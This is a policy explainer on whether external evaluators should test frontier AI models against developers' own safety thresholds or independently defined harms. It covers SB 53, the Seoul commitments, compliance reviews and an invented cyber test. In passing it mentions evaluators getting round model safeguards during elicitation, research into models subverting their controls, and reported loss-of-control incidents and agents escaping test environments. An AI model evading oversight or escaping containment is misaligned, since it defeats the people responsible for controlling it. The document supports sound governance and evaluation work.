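# Should external AI evaluators test against developers' own thresholds or independent definitions of harm?

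## What external evaluators do and what they can judge a model against

In an external evaluation, an organization outside the company that develops an AI model tests the model or reviews the company's safety practices. Most external evaluations concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which might help someone carry out a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic test for these abilities themselves. Outsiders repeat and extend that work because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to judge it favorably, and because some outsiders, especially government bodies, know things about attackers and weapons that a software company does not.

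A test produces a result, such as the share of tasks the model completed. Evaluators need a criterion to judge whether that result means the model is dangerous. Developers have published their own criteria, which are thresholds at which they promise to take more care. Governments, standards bodies and evaluators can also define harm independently. Evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which kind of criterion they use, and there is no settled rule on which kind external evaluators should choose.

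### The evaluators and their work

Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others are non-profits, such as METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and Transluce, which studies how models behave. A few are companies. Irregular works on security, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models.

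OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that external evaluators do for the company. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model, sometimes one without its usual safeguards, and draws its own conclusion about what the model can do. In a methodology review, outsiders check a test that the developer has run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI retrained a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organizations outside the big companies could have repeated that test, so external assessors reviewed the method and results and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. The third kind is expert probing, in which biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a model that refuses nothing and scored how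 much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, makes a simpler distinction between assessors who generate facts and those who analyse evidence. METR and the UK institute generate facts when they test for dangerous capabilities, and METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The distinction affects the choice of criterion. An assessor that only generates facts can publish a score and let readers draw the conclusion. A reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports a particular claim, so someone must already have written that claim.

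Evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. That year the heads of frontier companies promised embedded assessments, which give evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for models covertly working against their developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, which is to spend six weeks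 judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Evaluators who work inside a company still face the question of which criterion to judge its models against. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Because the developer words those claims, it partly sets the criterion.

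### From a test to a verdict

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the steps of a test. The models the institute had tested by then are long obsolete, but the order of the steps has not changed much.

The evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes how something a model can do could lead to harm, including who acts, with what help, and against what target. They then design tasks based on it. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like those of an inexperienced person, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded sessions with such users. Tasks range from written questions to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model equipped with software tools has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Experts may also probe the model by hand, or the evaluators may run an uplift study, which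 compares people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search. Nobody can safely test the real harm, so many tasks are stand-ins, and someone has to check that they represent the intended harm.

Evaluators next try to bring out the most that the model can do, which is called elicitation. They vary the prompts, query the model repeatedly, give it tools, train it further on similar tasks, or get round the safeguards that would make it refuse. If they make only a half-hearted effort, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The institute admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks that they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

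Scoring is often the easy part of an evaluation. In a capture-the-flag exercise, evaluators check whether the model found the flag. Written answers need a marking scheme, which a human expert or another language model applies. Evaluators also collect a baseline, such as how well experts, novices or earlier models did on the same task.

Up to this point, two evaluators with different ideas of what counts as dangerous can do identical work if they have chosen the same task. They start to differ when they choose the criterion for judging the model.

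*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of criterion. A capability threshold describes an ability beyond which a model poses too much risk. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much, for example that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to do X dollars of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The paper describes risk thresholds as the more principled of the two. They are also harder to test against. The score from a hacking exercise doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, how well their victims would defend themselves or how much the damage would cost, so an evaluator would have to estimate these separately.

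The last step is to decide whether the model is over the threshold or under it, or whether the evidence is inconclusive. The institute wanted eventually to specify, before testing, which results would put a model over each threshold. That order makes sense because people who have already seen a score can find reasons to set the threshold just above it. The institute also thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe. A verdict that a model is under a threshold is a narrower claim, which covers only that threshold and the tests used.

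### Safety frameworks and declared thresholds

Developers write their criteria into a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. External evaluators have to decide whether to test against these criteria. METR, itself an external evaluator, says it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September.

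METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards against misuse and some form of accountability. Eleven cover protecting the model's weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Nine have capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. People use "declared thresholds" to mean these capability thresholds and the promises attached to them.

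OpenAI's thresholds are among the most explicit. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself, and sets a High and a Critical level for each. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places a model at Critical if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also at Critical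 if it can plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI has since had to apply that threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced that early tests of its upcoming model Astra could not rule out the Critical level. After further testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. The threshold itself can also change. In mid-August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

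Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a detailed procedure for applying its thresholds. Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which is meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level. After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to that level and plan a response, which usually means safeguards. If the model has reached the critical level, they also estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and add a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether to release the model. Google defines its cyber threshold in terms of "uplift", the added help that a model gives attackers, so a test of what a model can do alone would fit OpenAI's threshold more directly than Google's.

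Declared thresholds are no longer always voluntary. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds and to comply with it, though developers still write the thresholds themselves.

### The double promise at Seoul

Thresholds became an industry-wide expectation at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon and Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits the companies to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. If nothing could keep a risk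 below the threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies set the thresholds, but "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with international agreements those governments have joined. The companies also have to explain how they arrived at the thresholds.

The commitments close with the line "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Taken seriously, that rules out thresholds too vague for any test to show a breach. Companies also promise to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their own adherence to them. These are separate jobs because a company can follow a weak framework or ignore a strict one. An evaluator who checks only adherence will give a good report to a company that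 follows a weak framework.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued their own text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics "to identify thresholds" at which risks would be severe without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors towards chemical or biological weapons and one with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight. They also said they had an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as a first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

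The companies made the firmer promise, though a voluntary one. They undertook to publish thresholds by a set date, while the ministers had a plan and "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the same summit. The ministers did not write that government thresholds would replace the companies' own, and the companies did not commit to adopting whatever the governments produced. Neither document has a rule for a model that is under one threshold and over the other, or for which threshold an evaluator should report against. The UK institute took the ministers' statement as a reason to begin identifying capability thresholds itself, so a state evaluator was drawing up criteria while the companies whose models it tested were drawing up theirs.

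### One result and three verdicts

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice of criterion. A model attacks a simulated company network. Without human help, it has to get in, move from machine to machine and copy a protected file. The network has flaws of a kind that many businesses leave unrepaired, and nobody is defending it. A human expert needs about a day for the job. The evaluators take care to elicit the model's full abilities and run the test ten times, and the model succeeds in six. They send the same records and score to two developers, A and B, and to a public body, each of which has its own criterion.

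| Whose criterion | What counts as dangerous | Verdict on 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Automated attacks on hardened targets | Not reached: the attack was automated, but the target was not hardened |
| Developer B | Significant help to a novice | Undecided: no novice took part in the test |
| Public body | Success in half the runs on a task that takes an expert a day | Reached |

Developer A's verdict is correct by its own threshold, even though the model broke into the network six times. That verdict depends largely on the word "hardened". If the evaluators had fixed some of the flaws before the test, they and the developer might have disagreed about whether the network counted as hardened.

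Developer B could argue either way. If a novice can start the model and leave it to finish the task, the model has provided all the help the novice needs. On the other hand, the evaluators set up the tools and wrote the instructions, which a novice might not have been able to do. An uplift study with real novices would give B a firmer answer than the ten runs can.

The public body's criterion gives the clearest verdict, but it leaves out who might use the model and whether anyone would be defending the network. Ten runs is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would succeed at least six times in about one in six such tests. The model is over the public body's threshold if that threshold refers to the observed runs, but if it refers to the underlying rate, the evaluators need more runs to be confident.

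Everyone in the example reads the score correctly, but A and the public body disagree about which standard to compare it with, so testing the same task more carefully would not resolve their disagreement. There are three positions on who should set that standard for an external evaluator. The first is that evaluators should test against the developer's declared thresholds, because those are the points at which the developer has promised to act. The second is that they should test against an independent definition of harm, because a company should not set the standard by which it is judged. The third is that they should do both, checking in a compliance review whether the developer has done what its framework says, and separately using an independent definition to judge whether the framework is good enough.

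## The case for testing against developers' declared thresholds

Those who want evaluators to use declared thresholds propose that the evaluator take only the criterion from the developer. The evaluator would still design the tests, elicit the model's full abilities and reach its own verdict on whether the model has reached the threshold. In a compliance review, it could also check whether the company kept its promises.

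Four arguments support this position, and they are not equally strong.

### Developers know most about their models

Writing a useful threshold requires knowing which abilities the next model is likely to have, how those abilities show up in tests, and how well particular safeguards work. The argument also depends on two premises, that most of this knowledge is inside the companies and that the companies cannot publish much of it. If so, an outsider who writes a definition of harm has less information than the developer had, and may base it on a danger that mattered two models ago but no longer does.

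Both premises have good support. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, holds that frontier companies have much of the relevant technical expertise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the knowledge gap also exists within companies, because directors, senior managers and staff on other projects often cannot see whether colleagues are following the framework. Four people worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for secrecy: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

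But a developer that knows better than anyone how often its model completes a hacking exercise may still know less than an intelligence agency about who would use the model and against whom. The argument that developers know their models best therefore works better for thresholds that describe a capability than for those that describe deaths or damage. It also depends on developers being candid, since a company that can predict its next model's score could set the threshold just above it.

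The knowledge gap between developers and evaluators may also be narrowing. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's, to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. If that works, evaluators will be better able to write criteria themselves, and this argument will weaken.

### A published promise is a definite thing to check

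The second argument is that testing against a developer's published promise avoids disputes over the definition of danger. When a developer and a public body judge the same test by different definitions, neither can show that the other is wrong. A finding is more useful if it rests on a standard that the company wrote and published itself, because the company can hardly dismiss it. The evaluator then has to establish only what the model can do and what the company did. The promise also states what should happen next, unlike a score against someone else's definition.

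Several groups could use such a finding. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so evidence that competitors are keeping their promises could reduce the pressure to release an untested model. Directors would learn whether staff follow a policy the board may have approved. Homewood and colleagues also expect, based on research into audits elsewhere, that employees will follow a framework more closely if they know someone will check, and that they will sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told their managers.

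This argument assumes that developers' promises are definite, so it is weaker when a framework is loosely worded. Homewood and colleagues quote OpenAI's original 2023 framework, in which the company called its risk thresholds "speculative", and a 2025 policy in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. No reviewer could find Anthropic in breach of the second statement, because "may" leaves the company free not to consult anyone. Homewood and colleagues warn that when promises are this loose, a review can become a box-ticking exercise.

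### Requiring firms to keep their own rules

The third argument is that governments cannot yet write good technical rules for frontier AI, but they can require each company to write down how it will control the danger and then follow that plan. If governments wait until they can write good rules, serious harm may come first. Officials can enforce a company's plan without knowing the best method themselves, and what they learn by doing so should help them write better rules later.

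Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out this reasoning for other industries in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which sorts regulation by the stage at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule specifies which equipment or method a firm must use. A performance-based rule limits the outcome, such as the amount of a pollutant, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards, plan how to control them, and usually carry out the plan.

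Coglianese and Lazer thought that technology-based rules suit industries whose firms are much alike, since one method will fit them all, and that performance-based rules suit harms that inspectors can measure easily. Management-based rules are most attractive when firms differ and outcomes are hard to measure. Outcomes are clearly hard to measure in frontier AI, because catastrophes are rare and a year without one is little evidence that a company was careful. It is less clear that frontier developers differ much, as there are few of them and they build similar products. The better reason not to prescribe a method in AI is that methods change so quickly. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they respond too early and leave society exposed if they delay.

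Food safety, one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, shows how such a rule works. A processor identifies the points at which food could become contaminated, sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records what it does when a batch misses the limit. A declared threshold works similarly. But food processors could draw on a great deal of microbiology when they set their limits, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The US Department of Agriculture also didn't rely on the processors' limits alone. Under its 1996 rule for meat and poultry, it tested raw products for salmonella against its own standard.

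Coglianese and Lazer also noted that a firm may treat planning as a formality when its interests diverge from the public's. The government then has to check more than whether a plan exists. For frontier AI, that means someone has to check what the company does after a model crosses a threshold.

### Access for an agreed check

The fourth argument is that testing against a developer's own thresholds may give evaluators better access. Evaluators often need unreleased models, internal logs and conversations with staff, and they usually get these only if the developer agrees. A developer is more likely to agree if it knows in advance what will be tested and has accepted the standard. An evaluator may therefore learn more by accepting the developer's criterion than by insisting on its own and testing only through a public interface.

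Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to commission outside reviews of their compliance with their own frameworks. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports in the year before Anthropic gave it employee-like access, which suggests that a limited check can build the trust needed for a broader one.

It is harder to show that access depends on accepting the developer's thresholds, and for now that argument rests mainly on a plausible guess about how companies behave. OpenAI has agreed to give access to Apollo Research and Transluce, but neither evaluator's job is to check whether the company has kept to a threshold. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to let evaluators keep full editorial control and to encourage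 them to report where their conclusions differ from those of company staff. If companies accept those conditions, evaluators will have less need to accept developers' thresholds in exchange for access.

### How a compliance review works

A compliance review tests a developer against its own declared thresholds. Homewood and colleagues distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether a company's framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk.

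The authors find that no type of firm has all the skills needed for a compliance review. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have experience with compliance work and protecting secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but had never carried out a compliance review when the authors wrote. Consultants, security auditors, AI audit firms and law firms also each lack some of these skills. One solution is for an accounting firm to run the review and subcontract the technical work to a specialist evaluator.

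What the reviewers can find depends on what they are able to see. The authors sort the possible evidence into four tiers:

- Structural information shows how the company means to govern itself, and includes organization charts and board minutes.
- Procedural information shows how it has turned those intentions into processes, through internal reports, system documentation and approval emails.
- Operational information comes from interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and following a piece of work from start to finish.
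- Technical information includes test results, system logs and the reviewers' own tests of the model.

Reviewers who examine only the structural tier can learn that a company has a safety committee, but not whether anyone told the committee that a model had crossed a threshold. The capability tests that external evaluators already run belong to the technical tier, so they are one piece of evidence among many in a full review.

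Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data stored by Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

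The reviewers then have to turn the framework into something they can grade. The easiest way is to grade each promise as written, but the grade for a vague promise depends heavily on who reads it. Alternatively, the company or a contractor can translate each promise into controls, which are specific measures that are either in place or not. In the paper's example, a company aims to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model, and its controls might include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threat model every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewers check a random selection of controls and note where the company has departed from them.

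A third method is to grade how mature a process is, usually on five levels. If a company has promised to forecast when models will reach its thresholds, the lowest level means it makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, which is often the target, it makes them consistently and managers use them in their decisions. At the fifth, its forecasters consistently perform as well as the best in the world. According to the paper, this method probably goes further than a compliance review needs, because compliance requires only one level.

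They suggest three versions of the whole exercise, and a company can mix them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
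| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result; key parties get a summary | The public gets a summary; key parties get detailed results |
| If the company fails | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

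Homewood and colleagues think a leading company commissioning its first review could achieve the minimalist or more ambitious version. The minimalist version would give outsiders very little, though, because a company could fail the review, announce only that it had taken place, and release its model on schedule. The comprehensive version is much stronger, but the company still decides in advance which areas are important enough to delay its work, and it may act only on the findings it agrees with.

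A good process can still produce a wrong answer. Staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success. A reviewer that wants to keep a large client may be too generous. One proposed safeguard is to choose a reviewer that sells the company no other services.

### California's SB 53

In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives a developer's promises legal force. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces the law to an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which set out its ideas in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) under the motto "trust but verify". SB 53 followed in September 2025.

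As enacted, SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it checks whether a model has reached them, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

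The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, this includes statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith are exempt. Failing to follow one's own framework is also a violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and go up to $1 million for each one. For the smallest company that the law treats as large, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case might hurt it more than the fine.

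SB 53 does not leave everything to the developer, because it defines catastrophic risk itself. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident the model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
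- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold for harm is far lower than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so an incident could far exceed California's and still fall well short of OpenAI's. The law requires OpenAI to explain how its thresholds address the risks California has defined, but it doesn't require any particular level, so the company decides which capabilities would create too much risk of those harms.

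*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law's measures as a way to generate evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues develop that idea a year later. In their account, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write later policies. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

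So far the law has done more to build trust than to verify compliance. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California had no systematic way to find out whether companies were complying and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. A year later, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still thought that California needed to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The best practical case for testing against declared thresholds may be that the legal duty already exists and external evaluators could supply the evidence the state needs to enforce it.

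### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the president's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of checks:

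- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor judges the company against controls that the company designed. Reuters describes the auditors' task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The accord contains one shared standard, that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but the auditor would still have to ask the developer what it had intended.

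The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish.

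A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Mascellino reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

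Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. If an auditor agrees to examine only a few controls and finds that they work, a customer may take the report as approval of the whole system.

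The accord is still a test of the idea that companies give access to evaluators whose checks they have agreed to. Anthropic mentioned signing it in the same post that announced METR's new access, and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. That goes well beyond what the accord requires. If the other five companies do something similar, the argument from access will look much stronger.

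### Will companies promise less?

One objection is that companies will protect themselves by promising less. Suppose a company has promised to delay a release until outside experts have tested its safeguards. While nobody checks, the company gets good publicity and can break the promise with little consequence. Once a reviewer checks, it can keep the promise, risk a bad report or rewrite the sentence to say that it "may consult" experts "where appropriate". Rewriting is the easiest choice. A reviewer can also find more violations of a strict framework than of a loose one, so the most careful company could get the worst report.

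The usual remedy for vague promises makes this problem worse. Homewood and colleagues advise companies to replace optional clauses with if-then commitments, which state exactly what will trigger an action. Such commitments make a review more informative, but they also make a breach easier to prove, so a company worried about failing has a reason to ignore the advice.

Defenders of declared thresholds have some good replies. A company that weakens its framework has to do so in public, and in California it must also give a reason, so journalists and rival companies can compare the versions. Reviewers can report which promises were too vague to check, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, and treat that vagueness as a finding. A strict promise may also win a company customers if an outsider has confirmed it. A modest promise that the company demonstrably keeps may be more useful than a strong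 one that nobody checks.

It is too early to say which effect is larger. Outside reviews of this kind are new, and companies also rewrite their frameworks for other reasons. OpenAI, for example, was revising its framework in August 2026 after a security breach. But the replies mostly address promises that a company quietly weakens or makes vague. They are much less useful against a company that openly sets a high threshold, words it precisely and keeps to it. SB 53 does not forbid this, and the company would pass a compliance review. An evaluator needs a view of the harm that does not come from the developer to object that the threshold is too high.

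## The case for testing against independently defined harms

An evaluator with an independent definition of harm can find a model too dangerous even when its developer has kept all its safety commitments. Supporters of this approach accept that developers know their own models best, but argue that companies are badly placed to decide how much danger the public should tolerate.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

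A developer earns money when it releases a powerful model, but much of the possible damage would fall on people who never bought anything from it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than those patients would. Lawsuits can partly correct this, but no company could compensate the victims of an attack that killed thousands.

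Setting a limit on risk also takes more than technical knowledge. Koessler and colleagues list three judgments it requires: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define such limits, though they want companies to start experimenting in the meantime. Regulators in other industries already make these judgments. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

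This argument supports definitions set by governments more than independent definitions in general. A non-profit evaluator that writes its own definition may be more neutral than the developer, but nobody elected it to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### The temptation to set the threshold too high

A developer that can predict its next model's score can set its threshold just above that score and release the model without breaking a promise. This can happen without bad faith, because people who have spent a year building something tend to find the arguments for releasing it persuasive. Koessler and colleagues think a limit on risk can guard against this kind of motivated reasoning, and the protection is stronger if the company can't move the limit.

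They also point out that a company that can't change an outside limit may be tempted to produce an artificially low estimate of the risk instead. Someone independent therefore has to do the measuring as well. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, warned that developers could train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suit them. The interviews date from early 2024, when outside testing was much less developed, so they are weak evidence about practice today. Companies still have the same incentive, though some may resist it.

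### One list for every developer

A company's framework covers only the dangers the company chose to include. Senator Maria Cantwell published a list in October 2026 that includes several dangers OpenAI's framework does not track: radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure testing environments. An evaluator who tests only against OpenAI's three categories could miss these dangers, or notice them and have no threshold to report them against.

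Developers' thresholds can also take effect too late. OpenAI's High threshold restricts deployment, but a model can do damage before then. In 2026 several groups complained to the Senate about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

A common definition would also make it possible to compare models. If one developer's threshold concerns attacks on hardened targets and another's concerns help to novices, a government can't tell from their verdicts which model is more dangerous, or whether the two companies need the same safeguards. RAND, a research organization, examined seven security compliance regimes in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that they aim to improve security by enforcing common standards. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers all test against the same four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results. Shared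 categories would help but aren't enough, because two companies can both report on cyberattacks and still use different tasks, amounts of elicitation and thresholds.

Too many independent definitions would again make models hard to compare. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework has to override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. But one shared definition that every developer had to report against would be enough to compare models, even if states had other requirements.

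### Building a definition, step by step

To write an independent definition, someone has to choose a harm, describe a threat model, identify the capability the threat depends on, build tasks that test for it, measure how well people do on those tasks, and set the threshold. Policy documents contain usable wording for the harm and the capability. The tasks and scores in the two examples below are illustrative.

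For a biological attack, for example, the harm should be defined specifically enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. California's SB 53 offers one version, in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon and more than 50 people die or are seriously injured. The threat model identifies who would carry out the attack. Ministers at the Seoul summit were worried about help to non-state actors, so whoever writes the threat model might choose a small group with some scientific education and no experience of weapons.

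The writer then asks what stops such a group today. Advice from a model changes little if the group lacks money or materials, but if it lacks expertise, the dangerous capability is standing in for an expert. METR's template for a safety framework, which developers can adapt, similarly describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "expert-level guidance". A quiz on textbook facts would be a poor test of this capability, because the group can already read textbooks.

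As a stand-in for the real task, evaluators might ask specialists to write questions about problems that arise in harmless laboratory work and aren't answered in books. They would give the questions to novices with an internet search, novices with the model, and experts. Suppose the novices without the model solve 10 per cent, the novices with it 45 per cent and the experts 60 per cent. The model has then closed 70 per cent of the gap between novices and experts. Whoever sets the threshold still has to judge whether that is too much, because further measurement can't determine that.

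The same steps apply to a cyberattack, but the difficulties come in different places. SB 53 again supplies a harm, in this case more than $1 billion of damage to property. The threat model could be a criminal gang that uses the model as an assistant, or a model that carries out the whole attack alone. METR's template covers attacks "at a sophistication level typically requiring well-resourced human experts", which could fit either. The writer should still choose one, because a model assisting a gang must give clear advice, while a model working alone must recover from its own mistakes over many hours.

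Cyberattack tasks are easier to build than biology tasks because evaluators can have a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone and check exactly how far it got. To set a human baseline, they can have professional teams attack the same network and record how often they succeed and how long they take. The threshold might then be that the model breaks in as often as the professionals do, at a price a gang could afford. The definition also has to specify whether anyone is defending the network.

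Even a model over that line might not do $1 billion of damage, because the cost of a real attack also depends on how many organizations have the same flaw and how quickly they repair it.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A capability threshold, such as matching a professional team, describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be. When Koessler and colleagues explained this difference for frontier AI in 2024, developers had started to publish capability thresholds, but none seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

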